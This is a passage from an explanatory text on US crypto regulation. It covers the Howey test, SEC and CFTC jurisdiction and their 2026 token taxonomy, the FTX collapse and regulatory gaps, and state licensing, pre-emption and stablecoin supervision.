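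A token can also be both a security and a commodity, as the Ginnie Mae certificates were. Almost anything can be a commodity under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, so the dispute is almost entirely about whether a token is a security.

### The orange groves

The test for whether an unusual investment is a security comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company planted about 500 acres of citrus trees a year in Florida and offered half of the acreage to the public in narrow strips. Most buyers lived outside the state and knew nothing about growing oranges. The company urged them to sign a ten-year contract with its sister firm, which took possession of the land, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the profit. Buyers were told they could expect a return of about 10 percent a year.

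Two lower courts treated the deal as an ordinary land sale with a management agreement attached, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Securities Act of 1933 lists the "investment contract" as a type of security but doesn't define it, so the justices defined it as a scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits from the efforts of a promoter or someone else. They held that the land's own value made no difference and that an honest mistake about the law was no excuse. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he thought the lower courts had good grounds for treating the land and the service as separate deals. Nine of the 51 buyers had never signed the service contract.

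The "investment of money" can be cash, goods or work, but the buyer has to give something up for the asset. People who are sent free tokens they did not ask for have not invested.

Investors are in a "common enterprise" if their fortunes are tied together, as they were in Howey, where the fruit was pooled. Courts disagree about whether it is also enough for each investor's fortunes to depend on the promoter's.

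Most of the arguments are about whether buyers expect to profit from other people's efforts. A family that buys a flat to live in is not relying on anyone to make it a profit. The 1946 opinion referred to profits "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts have asked whether other people do the managerial work, not just clerical work, that decides if the venture succeeds. Courts have treated some sales of beavers, chinchillas and whisky as investment contracts, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026).

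### Bitcoin, a new token and a resale

People who buy bitcoin invest money and usually hope for a profit, but no company pools their money or promises to raise the price. Bitcoin's anonymous creator disappeared years ago, and the network runs on software that thousands of unconnected people maintain. The price depends on supply and demand, like the price of gold, so bitcoin does not meet the test for a security.

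Now suppose a startup sells 100 million tokens at 10 cents each to build a network for renting out computer storage. Customers will use the tokens to pay for storage, but the network doesn't work yet. The startup tells buyers that its engineers will finish the network within a year and that demand will then push up the price. Buyers have put $10 million into one venture and depend on the engineers for their profit. This sale meets every part of the test, even though the tokens may become useful later.

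Six months later, an investor who paid $1,000 for 10,000 of these tokens sells them on an exchange for $5,000. The new buyer has no contract with the startup, which receives none of the $5,000. But the new buyer is still counting on the same engineers to finish the network.

A resold share is still a security because it gives each new holder rights against the company, but a token often carries no such rights. One can argue that a resold token is like an orange from the Howey grove, which is not a security when someone buys it in a shop. One can also argue that it is like a strip of the grove with the service contract still attached. Most crypto trading consists of resales, so the legal status of most trading depends on which comparison is right.

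### Bitcoin, The DAO and ether

The CFTC acted first, in September 2015, when it settled a case against Coinflip, which ran an unregistered market in bitcoin options, and declared bitcoin a commodity. The declaration followed easily from the 1974 definition. In December 2017 two Chicago exchanges began trading bitcoin futures under the CFTC's supervision.

The SEC set out its position in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an organization without a legal form that had sold tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, another cryptocurrency. The DAO planned to invest the money in projects that token holders would vote on, but a hacker took about a third of it first. The SEC applied the Howey test and concluded that the tokens were securities. It brought no charges, but meant the report as a warning to others.

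In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that oversees companies' share offerings, said in a speech that current sales of ether were not securities transactions. He set aside the original fundraising for Ethereum and argued that the network had since become so decentralized that buyers no longer depended on one group's efforts. This meant that a token could start out under securities law and later fall outside it. But Hinman was giving his own view, and he didn't say how decentralized a network had to be. Emails released in a later court case showed that some colleagues had warned him the speech could add to the confusion.

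### The enforcement campaign

The SEC's early cases were mostly about fundraising, and it won the main ones. In 2020 it stopped the messaging company Telegram from issuing tokens that investors had paid $1.7 billion for, and won its case against Kik, another messaging company, which had raised about $100 million. In 2022 it won its case against LBRY, a video-sharing network.

Gary Gensler, who became SEC chairman in 2021, said that most tokens were securities and that platforms trading them should register. The SEC brought 24 crypto cases in roughly the first half of 2023, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs*. That June it sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges. These suits extended its campaign from the companies that created tokens to the platforms where strangers resold them, and resales are the hardest part of the legal question.

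### Ripple, Terraform and Coinbase

Three judges in the same Manhattan courthouse, home of the federal court for the Southern District of New York (SDNY), then reached different answers.

| Ruling | Sales in dispute | Stage of the case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple, July 2023, Judge Torres | Ripple's own sales of its token, XRP | After both sides had gathered evidence | Sales to institutions were investment contracts, but anonymous sales on exchanges were not |
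| Terraform, July 2023, Judge Rakoff | Terraform's tokens, bought directly or on exchanges | Before the evidence | The SEC's case could go ahead for both |
| Coinbase, March 2024, Judge Failla | Customers' trades in 13 tokens created by others | Before the evidence | Most of the SEC's case could go ahead |

Ripple sold $728 million of XRP to institutions under written contracts and $757 million on exchanges, according to SDNY's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ripple Labs, Inc* (2023). Judge Analisa Torres decided that the institutions reasonably expected Ripple to use their money to make XRP more valuable. Buyers on exchanges couldn't have known whether their money went to Ripple or another seller, she wrote in a passage that HackerNoon's *SEC v. Ripple* reprints. Ripple's sales were less than 1 percent of XRP trading, so a buyer was probably paying someone else. Torres did not decide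 whether resales by other owners were securities transactions.

Eighteen days later, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected her approach in SDNY's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Terraform Labs Pte. Ltd* (2023). He let the SEC proceed with its claim that Terraform had committed a multibillion-dollar fraud. He wrote that "Howey makes no such distinction between purchasers", as quoted in JD Supra's *Federal Court in Terraform Labs Rejects*. He reasoned that a reasonable person who heard Terraform's promises would expect profits from its work, whoever sold them the token.

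Katherine Failla applied similar reasoning to the exchange Coinbase, which argued that a resale could not involve an investment contract if the buyer had no contract with the token's creator. She answered that Howey had never required a formal contract. She also distinguished tokens from collectibles such as trading cards, because a token has little value apart from the network its developers are building. She dismissed only the SEC's claim about Coinbase's wallet software.

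The judges disagreed partly because their cases were at different stages. As Katten's *A Disagreement Among Judges in the Same Courthouse Arises* points out, Torres ruled after extensive fact-finding. Rakoff and Failla were deciding whether to dismiss claims early, so they had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. But this can't be the whole explanation, because that December, after seeing the evidence, Rakoff ruled that several of Terraform's tokens were securities.

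The judges disagreed about what a buyer relies on. Torres looked at where the money went, while Rakoff looked at what the promoter had promised. Rakoff's view fits the purpose of the 1933 act better, since a small investor on an exchange may have read the same promises as a hedge fund and needs the protection more. But its limits are hard to define, because a toymaker that promises to keep its dolls scarce also gives second-hand buyers a reason to expect a profit.

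Neither 2023 ruling bound other courts, as Mayer Brown's *Ripple Is Not a Tidal Wave* (2023) noted, and no appeals court has settled the question. In January 2025 Failla gave Coinbase permission to appeal early because judges disagreed about resales, but the SEC dropped the case the next month. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals that August, which left Ripple with a $125 million penalty.

### Whether firms ignored the law

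The SEC's defenders say that firms knew the law and broke it because compliance was expensive. The Supreme Court had made the Howey test flexible so that promoters could not escape it by inventing new kinds of schemes. The SEC told the industry in its 2017 DAO report that the test applied to tokens, and it then won cases against Telegram, Kik and LBRY. In the defenders' view, a startup that sells tokens to raise $10 million for a network it promises to build is doing much the same thing as a company that sells shares.

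Critics, including SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called the SEC's approach "regulation by enforcement" because, in their view, the agency sued people instead of writing rules they could follow. Coinbase formally asked for such rules in July 2022, and the SEC refused in December 2023. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to explain its refusal properly.

Registration was also harder than the SEC suggested. If Coinbase had registered as a securities exchange, it could have listed only registered tokens, and there were almost none. To register a token, the people behind it would have had to complete forms designed for companies, which require disclosure of directors' pay but not of who can change the software or create more tokens. Coinbase's customers would have had to trade through brokers. Coinbase could instead have removed every token that was a security,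 but the SEC had named only 13 of the more than 200 tokens on the exchange, and did not claim that those were the only securities.

The CFTC added to firms' doubt. It and the SEC both claimed authority over crypto, sometimes with very little coordination, as Riely and colleagues note. In March 2023, for example, the CFTC sued Binance and described ether as a commodity. The next month, SEC chair Gensler would not tell a House committee whether ether was a security.

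The SEC's defenders are mostly right about fundraising, at least after 2017. Even Judge Torres agreed with the agency about Ripple's direct sales to institutions. The critics have the better argument about exchanges, since federal judges disagreed on how the law treated resales. The SEC chose not to write rules for exchanges, although some firms would probably have objected to any rule that required full disclosure.

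### The reversal

Gensler left when President Trump took office in January 2025. On January 21 Uyeda, the acting chairman, created a task force to clarify which tokens were securities. It received more than 300 written submissions. Over the following months the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase, Binance and several other firms. Its staff also issued statements on activities they did not regard as securities transactions. One covered meme coins, which are tokens based on jokes or celebrities; Trump had launched his own three days before his inauguration.

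On March 11, 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins and CFTC chairman Michael Selig signed the agencies' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), an agreement to stop fighting over jurisdiction. The agencies plan to define products jointly, tell each other about proposals for new crypto products, and consult at the start of any investigation where their powers might overlap. They also endorse "not regulating through enforcement", a plain rejection of Gensler's approach.

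The memorandum changes neither agency's legal powers and creates no binding obligations. Berger, Fallon and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC and CFTC Sign Landmark Memorandum of Understanding on Regulatory Harmonization* that Selig was the CFTC's only commissioner at the time. The other seats were vacant, so no other commissioner could have disagreed with him.

### Five kinds of token

Six days later, the SEC issued an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto, and the CFTC said it would enforce the Commodity Exchange Act in line with that interpretation. The SEC and CFTC sort tokens into five categories.

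| Category | Examples | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity, which people need in order to use a working network | Bitcoin, ether, XRP, Solana | No |
| Digital collectible, such as art or a meme coin | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool, such as a ticket or membership | Ethereum domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | Dollar tokens from approved issuers | Depends on the type |
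| Digital security | A share recorded on a blockchain | Yes |

The agencies name 16 digital commodities in the main text, all of which already had futures trading on exchanges that the CFTC oversees. Two of them, Solana and Cardano, were among the 13 tokens in the SEC's 2023 case against Coinbase. A footnote adds LBRY's token. The SEC may still have been right to sue LBRY, because the agencies separate a token from the deal in which someone sells it. Howey, for example, sold orange groves, which are not securities, in a way that made the deal a security.

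### How a token enters and leaves securities law

Under the interpretation, a token falls under securities law when its issuer persuades people to buy it by promising to do important managerial work that should earn them a profit. The promise has to come from the issuer or someone acting for it, so a fan's posts don't count, and it has to reach buyers before or during the sale. A detailed plan with a budget, named staff and a timetable probably counts as such a promise.

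Suppose the storage startup publishes such a plan in January and sells its tokens. It must register the sale or qualify for an exemption. In June the network is still unfinished, and buyers on an exchange reasonably expect the startup to complete it. The January promise therefore still applies to the tokens, so resales are securities transactions too. In December the startup finishes the work and publicly announces it. After that, securities law no longer covers trades in the tokens.

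The tokens can also fall outside securities law if the startup fails. It might announce in September that it is giving up, or it might do nothing for so long that no reasonable buyer still expects it to build the network. Either way, the startup remains liable if it broke the registration rules or misled investors before then.

This approach borrows from both sides of the court split. An issuer's promises can still apply when people buy the token on an exchange, as in Rakoff's ruling. The token itself is not a security, as in Torres's ruling, so its connection to those promises can end. The approach also keeps Hinman's idea that a token can leave securities law, but the token no longer has to become decentralized first. The issuer only has to do what it promised. If it promised decentralization, its own definition of the word applies.

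The agencies' test gives issuers an incentive to disclose less, even though the agencies encourage them to give full details. The agencies consider vague promises, with no milestones or funding, unlikely to create a reasonable expectation of profit. So a startup that publishes a careful plan has probably sold a security, while one that makes only vague promises probably hasn't.

Exchanges also have to work out when each issuer has kept its promises, which may be unclear for months. Firms can ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, a statement that the staff will not recommend a case against them, but each letter helps only one token. *The SEC Just Called Canton Coin a Digital Commodity, Not a Security* (Daodu, 2026) reported in November that the staff had issued a letter describing Canton Coin as a digital commodity.

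### Why an interpretation is easy to undo

To make or repeal a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and justify its final choice. The SEC skipped those steps when it issued its interpretation in March, because the law exempts interpretations from them, and invited comments afterwards. A future SEC could withdraw the interpretation just as quickly. The SEC replaced its staff's 2019 guidance on tokens in a single footnote of the new document.

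Judges don't have to follow the agencies' interpretation. The SEC acknowledged that Howey remains binding, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. Investors who lose money on a token can still sue its issuer for selling an unregistered security, and a judge who agrees with Rakoff could rule for them even if the agencies call the token a digital commodity. The Securities Act protects people who rely in good faith on an SEC rule, but that protection may not cover an interpretation.

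States can also depart from the SEC's position, because they have their own securities laws. In April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, Oregon sued the company over many of the same kinds of trades.

The SEC has since proposed formal rules that would exempt some token sales from registration and allow some projects to no longer be subject to securities law, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions*. Final rules would be harder for a later commission to reverse, but only Congress can change the definition of a security that the courts apply.

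## FTX and the missing federal regulator for spot crypto exchanges

Regulators have agreed since 2015 that bitcoin is a commodity, but this classification did not give the exchanges where people buy it a federal regulator. In November 2022 FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, collapsed owing its customers almost $9 billion. Its failure became the main evidence in the debate over whether the lack of a federal regulator matters.

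### What the CFTC can do in a spot market

A spot market trades assets for immediate delivery, usually within two days. The CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation there, but it can't make a spot exchange register, set its capital, inspect its books or tell it how to store customers' property. These limits apply even on a futures exchange that the CFTC supervises, according to *Listed Spot Crypto Trading Initiative* (2025), a letter from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. If such an exchange lists spot bitcoin beside its bitcoin futures, the CFTC's rules cover only the futures. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, reads the law the same way in *Request for Input on Recommendations for the CFTC* (2025).

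The CFTC therefore usually learns of spot fraud from a tip or another agency. Three weeks after FTX failed, its then chairman, Rostin Behnam, told senators that the agency had brought more than 60 crypto cases since 2014, with penalties of just over $820 million. He said that by the time it could act, it was already too late for the victims (Behnam, *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture*, 2022). He added that without a whistleblower, the CFTC had no legal authority even "to ask about an unregulated entity" (quoted in FXStreet, *US Senate committee hearing on FTX fail brings gaps in regulatory authority*, 2022).

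The same limit does much less harm with wheat, because a miller who buys wheat takes it away, but people who buy bitcoin often leave it with the exchange, which then acts as marketplace, broker and custodian.

### The 28-day rule

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC fuller power over spot trades in which an ordinary customer buys a commodity with money borrowed from the seller or the exchange. The law treats these trades as futures, and they can take place only on a licensed futures exchange. The main exception is for trades in which the buyer actually receives the commodity within 28 days. Individuals with more than $10 million invested generally don't count as ordinary customers.

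Suppose a customer puts up $2,000 and borrows $8,000 from an exchange to buy $10,000 of bitcoin. If the exchange hands over all the bitcoin within 28 days and keeps no claim on it after that, this is an ordinary sale and the CFTC can only pursue fraud. If the exchange holds the bitcoin as security until the customer repays the $8,000, the customer does not count as having received it, and the exchange needs a licence.

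In 2021, the CFTC fined the exchange Kraken $1.25 million. Kraken had lent customers money to buy tokens and required them to repay within 28 days, but it kept control of the tokens until they did. The CFTC decided that Kraken had therefore not delivered the tokens. *CFTC's Spot Trading Crypto Initiative and Request for Comment* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as an example of how the agency applied its 2020 guidance on delivery. The CFTC withdrew that guidance in December 2025, saying in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to reconsider it after five years of changes in the market. The 28-day exception for delivery is still in the law.

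A customer who buys $10,000 of bitcoin mostly with borrowed money may get the full protection of a licensed exchange. If the customer instead pays the full price and leaves the bitcoin with the exchange, no federal rule governs how the exchange keeps it.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and he controlled both. By 2022, FTX's customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell so that other customers could always trade.

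An exchange normally makes a trader post collateral and closes the trader's positions if the collateral runs short. FTX's code let Alameda run a negative balance, with a $65 billion credit line, according to Parker's (2026) appeals court opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Some customers who thought they were sending dollars to FTX were paying them into Alameda's bank account.

If customers deposit $10 billion and Alameda draws out $8 billion, the customers' screens still show $10 billion. Nobody notices the shortfall as long as withdrawals stay below the remaining $2 billion. Banks also use deposits, but they do so openly, whereas FTX had promised customers that it would not use their money.

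Alameda's assets were mostly crypto, so as prices fell, its net worth dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022. Its lenders wanted their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Customers' money also went into real estate, other investments and political donations. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, put Alameda's borrowing from FTX at $13 billion. Bankman-Fried testified that he was surprised to learn in October of an $8 billion negative balance.

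### Nine days in November

On November 2, 2022, a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. A large part of it was FTT, a token FTX had created. The price of FTT depended on confidence in FTX, so Alameda could not count on selling it if FTX faced a crisis. On November 6, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said Binance would sell its FTT, worth $580 million, according to 6abc's *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*.

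Customers rushed to withdraw. Bankman-Fried posted that "FTX is fine" and later deleted the post. He said at his trial that he had believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, until the falling market cut that to just above zero. But customers had not agreed to depend on Alameda's investments. FTX ran out of money for withdrawals, agreed on November 8 to sell itself to Binance, and lost the deal a day later. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Its new managers concluded that the exchange had owed customers about $8.7 billion and had mixed their deposits with company money from the start (The Block, *FTX.com exchange owed customers $8.7 billion, debtors say*).

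A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. By Kaplan's count, customers lost $8 billion, FTX's shareholders $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Ellison, Singh and FTX co-founder Gary Wang pleaded guilty and testified against him. Bitcoin Magazine reported that Ellison served 14 months. The other two avoided prison. The appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence on June 12, 2026.

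### Four companies, one owner

Bankman-Fried controlled all of the more than 130 companies in the FTX group, and a few of them had much stricter supervisors than the main exchange. This makes FTX an unusually good natural experiment in the effects of supervision.

| Company | Supervisor | Rules on customers' assets | After November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX.com, the main exchange | Securities Commission of The Bahamas | Did not stop the transfers to Alameda | Bankrupt; first payments to customers in February 2025 |
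| FTX US, a spot exchange | States, through money-transmitter licences | No federal custody rules for spot crypto | Bankrupt |
| LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange and clearing house | CFTC | Separate from company money, with a yearly outside audit of crypto balances | Stayed open and solvent |
| FTX Japan | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Cash in trust; at least 95 percent of crypto in offline storage | Bankrupt, but customers could withdraw from February 2023 |

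The CFTC required LedgerX to keep customers' property apart from its own and to hold enough capital for up to a year of operating costs. LedgerX had more cash than all the bankrupt FTX companies combined. It kept its cash and crypto with outside custodians, whom the CFTC contacted almost daily during the crisis. To take those assets, Bankman-Fried would have had to get past people who didn't work for him, whereas at FTX.com he needed only a few colleagues and a change to the code.

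Japan tightened its rules after hackers stole about $530 million of tokens from the exchange Coincheck in 2018. When FTX began to fail, the Japanese regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. Although FTX Japan joined the group's bankruptcy, its customers waited about three months to withdraw, compared with more than two years at the main exchange. They also got their bitcoin back instead of a dollar payment.

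But these companies differed in more than their rules. FTX had bought LedgerX in 2021 and FTX Japan in April 2022. Each came with its own staff and systems, so Bankman-Fried's inner circle had less control over them than over the exchange it had built, and less time to gain it. LedgerX also handled mainly contracts that customers backed in full with their own money, which is an easier business to keep safe than an exchange with heavy borrowing. Behnam was asking senators for more power when he told them that LedgerX was "regulation working".

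The CFTC's separation rules have also failed elsewhere. Russell Wasendorf, who owned the futures broker Peregrine Financial, stole more than $200 million from customers over almost twenty years by forging bank statements, until the firm collapsed in 2012. Futures regulators then began checking customer balances electronically with the banks. The Peregrine case suggests that separation rules are not enough unless someone outside the firm checks that the customers' money is there. LedgerX and FTX Japan had both separation rules and outside checks, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each one mattered.

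### Fraud was already illegal

An inspector who compared customers' balances with FTX's holdings might have found the shortfall while it was much smaller. Some people object that FTX needed no new regulator, since stealing customers' money was a crime everywhere it operated. Existing law was enough to convict Bankman-Fried, but prosecutors acted only after the money had gone.

The CFTC's case against FTX shows how little the power to pursue fraud can do after an exchange has collapsed. In August 2024 the CFTC (2024) announced a $12.7 billion judgment against FTX and Alameda, the largest recovery for victims in its history. Both companies were bankrupt, so the judgment mostly distributed their remaining assets. The agency agreed to let victims be paid before it and not to seek a fine.

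### The Bahamas

Most of the missing money belonged to customers of FTX.com, which was based in the Bahamas and officially closed to Americans. Markets Media reported that a lawyer for the Blockchain Association, a crypto lobby group, doubted that a new American law would have worked on an overseas exchange. This objection is hard to answer because, although the CFTC can pursue foreign platforms that serve Americans, as it did with BitMEX and Binance, it has no general power to license an exchange in Nassau for customers in Singapore.

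A federal licence would have mattered more for FTX US. The crypto critic Molly White noted in *Annotated* that John Ray, who took over the group in bankruptcy, told Congress there was "clearly not" evidence for Bankman-Fried's claims that FTX US was solvent. Examiners at FTX US might also have asked about Alameda, but the CFTC's experience with LedgerX, another FTX company, gives reason to doubt it. The CFTC had supervised LedgerX throughout, yet Behnam said it had no authority to examine any other FTX company and could not see how they treated customers' property. LedgerX's separation from the rest of the group protected its customers but also kept the regulator from seeing the other companies. The OTS could at least examine AIG's parent company, but no American agency had that power over FTX.

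### The SEC's claim

SEC chairman Gary Gensler considered most tokens securities. If he was right, there was hardly any regulatory gap, and regulating FTX US required enforcing existing law rather than passing a new one.

Gensler did not claim that bitcoin, the largest token, was a security, so even if he was right about most other tokens, an exchange that listed only bitcoin would have had no federal market regulator. FSOC, on which Gensler sat, reported in October 2022 that there was a gap in the regulation of spot trading in tokens that were not securities. The SEC did not sue Coinbase or Binance over registration until seven months after FTX failed. Its first case against Bankman-Fried did not depend on whether tokens were securities, because it accused him of deceiving people who had paid more than $1.8 billion for shares in FTX itself, and shares are securities.

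### Repayment at November 2022 prices

Bankman-Fried has argued that FTX was only short of cash and that its customers were always going to get their money back. In one sense they did, because the bankruptcy plan a judge approved in October 2024 promised most of them about 119 percent of what FTX had owed them, measured in dollars on the day it filed.

A customer with $10,000 in cash on the exchange therefore did fairly well, apart from the wait. A customer with one bitcoin fared worse, because the plan valued it at $16,871 and the customer received about $20,000. When the first payments went out in February 2025, a bitcoin cost around $95,000, so that payment would have bought roughly a fifth of one. Bankruptcy law generally fixes claims on the filing date to treat all creditors by one measure, but this meant that customers missed the recovery in the price of something they thought they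 owned.

The money for repayment came partly from luck. White noted in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that some of the group's investments rose sharply after the collapse, above all a stake in the AI company Anthropic. Alameda had paid $500 million for the stake, and the bankruptcy managers sold it for about $1.3 billion. Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Dem Megadonor Sam Bankman-Fried Gets 25 Years in FTX Fraud Case*. The appeals court agreed that later gains were irrelevant to the crime. They are also a weak argument against regulation, since customers could just as easily have ended up with far less.

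### The bill that FTX supported

In August 2022 Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have given the CFTC authority over trading in tokens that are not securities. It would also have required platforms to register, keep customers' assets separate and limit conflicts of interest, and funded the supervision through fees on the industry. CFTC staff helped draft the bill, and Behnam supported it.

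Bankman-Fried also supported the bill, and he lobbied for it until FTX failed. In February 2022 he had asked the same committee to give the CFTC a larger role. He was one of the largest political donors that year, and his trial later showed that some of the money he donated belonged to customers.

Critics suspected that FTX was choosing its regulator. The CFTC had a budget of about $320 million, compared with roughly $2 billion at the SEC, and far less experience of protecting small investors. FTX already owned LedgerX and so had CFTC licences that many competitors lacked. It was also asking the CFTC to let LedgerX handle customers' leveraged trades without brokers. Behnam told the senators that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months about that request. Some crypto developers disliked the bill because they thought it would burden trading software that no company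 runs and that competed with exchanges like FTX.

Bankman-Fried's support for the bill only partly resembles Countrywide's move from the Federal Reserve to the more lenient OTS. Countrywide could change regulators by changing its charter, while FTX needed an act of Congress, and bitcoin had no stricter federal regulator to escape. The bill would also have barred FTX US from mixing customer money with its own, which FTX.com was doing. Bankman-Fried may have expected the rules never to reach FTX.com, his main exchange, or may have wanted the respectability of a federal licence. His support was a good reason to read the bill closely, especially for exemptions and for how the CFTC would pay for enough examiners, but it doesn't show that the CFTC was the wrong agency.

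After the collapse, Behnam offered to review the bill for weaknesses that FTX had exposed. The committee never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

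## State licences, federal charters and stablecoins

After the bill that FTX supported lapsed in January 2023, American crypto exchanges kept operating under state licences that legislators had designed for companies like Western Union. States still supervise a good deal of finance, and their rules often conflict with federal ones. A federal agency can sometimes exempt a firm from a state's rules without having equivalent rules of its own.

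### What a state licence covers

States charter roughly four-fifths of American banks, although national banks hold most of the assets. States also supervise insurers, usually alone. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders up to a limit, often $300,000 on a life policy, and raises the money from other insurers.

A company that moves money for customers needs a money-transmitter licence in almost every state, though Montana has long been an exception. Each licensing state checks the owners' backgrounds and the company's finances. A model law that state regulators drafted in 2021 sets out typical requirements. Under it, a company with $50 million of assets that owes its customers $40 million needs at least $1.5 million of capital, $40 million in safe assets and a bond of up to $500,000 in each state.

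These rules suit a company that holds dollars for a few days, but an exchange may hold a customer's bitcoin for years. Hawaii required exchanges to keep cash equal to the value of their customers' crypto, on top of the crypto itself, and Coinbase left the state in 2017 over this requirement. Other states accepted the crypto itself as the matching asset, or decided that their laws did not cover crypto.

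The licence also imposes few rules on trading. An examiner can check whether an exchange can pay its customers, but usually has no rules to enforce on which tokens it lists, whether it trades against its customers or how it treats an affiliate like Alameda.

### National banks and state lending laws

Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, became a serious dispute as subprime lending grew. North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgages in 1999, and other states followed. In 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's version did not apply to a national bank there, and in January 2004 it freed all national banks from most state limits on mortgage terms. It also stopped states from examining the banks' mortgage subsidiaries, a position the Supreme Court upheld in 2007.

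If a state bans penalties for repaying an expensive mortgage early, a homeowner who refinances a $200,000 loan from a state-licensed lender owes no penalty, but might owe $6,000 if a national bank owned the lender. The OCC's own rule banned loans that relied mainly on the value of the house instead of the borrower's ability to repay, but many state laws were much more detailed.

The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar compared national banks in states with and without such laws. After the 2004 rules, national banks in states with the laws made more loans with prepayment penalties. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors also made more loans that postponed repayment, apparently to compete with them.

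This is good evidence that pre-emption loosened lending, but not that it was a main cause of the crisis. By the OCC's count, national banks made only about a tenth of subprime loans in 2006. Some of the worst lenders, such as New Century and Ameriquest, had state licences throughout. The states pursued Ameriquest, which agreed to pay $325 million in January 2006, but by then it had made most of its loans.

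The OCC also stood to gain financially, because its funding comes from fees on the banks it supervises. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks from New York charters to national ones in 2004. JPMorgan was merging with a national bank that year, so it may have switched anyway.

In 2010 Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state law. Bank subsidiaries became subject to state law again, and the OCC now has to show that a particular state law prevents or significantly interferes with what national banks may do. In April 2026 it used its remaining power to block an Illinois law that would have banned card fees on taxes and tips, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026). On a $100 meal with $10 of tax and a $20 tip, the law would have cut a 2 percent fee from $2.60 to $2.

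### A national charter without deposits

In July 2018 the OCC invited financial-technology firms that take no deposits to apply for national bank charters. A payments company could then replace nearly fifty state licences with one federal charter. New York's Department of Financial Services and the association of state bank supervisors both sued.

The states had fees to protect, but they also had a reasonable worry about interest rates. New York generally caps small loans at 16 percent unless the lender has a special licence. A national bank may charge customers anywhere in the country the rate its home state allows. A lender with the new charter could therefore have set up in Utah, which has no general cap, and charged New Yorkers 36 percent. A borrower who owed $1,000 for a year would have paid $360 in interest instead of $160.

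A federal judge ruled for New York in 2019 because he read "the business of banking" to require taking deposits. An appeals court threw out his decision in 2021. It found that New York had not yet suffered any harm, since nobody had applied for the charter when the state sued. The courts never settled whether the charter was legal, and the OCC never granted one.

Crypto firms have also sought national trust charters, which are for companies that hold assets on behalf of others. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five applicants. Three, including the stablecoin issuer Paxos, were converting from state charters.

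### New York's BitLicense

New York wrote its own crypto rules in 2015, creating a licence known as the BitLicense. A licensed company must hold all the crypto it owes its customers and may lend or pledge that crypto only on their instructions. It also needs audited accounts, a cybersecurity programme, capital that the state's financial regulator sets case by case, and approval for any major new product.

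About ten companies, including Kraken, left New York within weeks. The exchange Bitstamp said applying cost around $100,000, a large sum for a startup, and Coinbase did not get its licence until January 2017. As a result, New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from for years.

FTX US never got a New York licence, so it couldn't serve New Yorkers. But New York's supervision did not always keep customers from losing access to their money. Gemini, an exchange with a New York trust charter, let customers earn interest by lending their crypto to a firm called Genesis. Genesis owed those customers about $900 million when it stopped withdrawals, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. They did not get their crypto back until 2024.

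The department also wrote the first detailed American rules for stablecoins. In June 2022 it told the issuers it supervised to back every token fully, redeem tokens within two business days and publish monthly reports from accountants.

Its hardest test was BUSD, a stablecoin that Paxos issued under the Binance brand. On February 13, 2023, the department ordered Paxos to stop creating the tokens because of unresolved problems with its oversight of Binance. About $16 billion of BUSD was in circulation. Paxos kept redeeming the tokens at a dollar each, so holders could cash out without a loss. Binance pleaded guilty to federal money-laundering violations that November, which made the order look well judged.

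However, many holders moved to USDT, a stablecoin issued by the offshore company Tether. New York had barred Tether from doing business with state residents in 2021, after an investigation found that the company had misled people about its reserves. USDT grew from about $68 billion to $80 billion in the six weeks after the order, partly because of trouble at another stablecoin, USDC. Although New York could wind down a stablecoin in an orderly way, it couldn't stop people elsewhere from switching to a riskier one.

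### How a stablecoin resembles a money market fund

A stablecoin issuer takes a customer's dollar, creates a token and invests the dollar in safe assets such as Treasury bills. It promises to buy the token back for a dollar. A money market fund makes nearly the same promise, and both can suffer the kind of run that ruined the Reserve Primary Fund.

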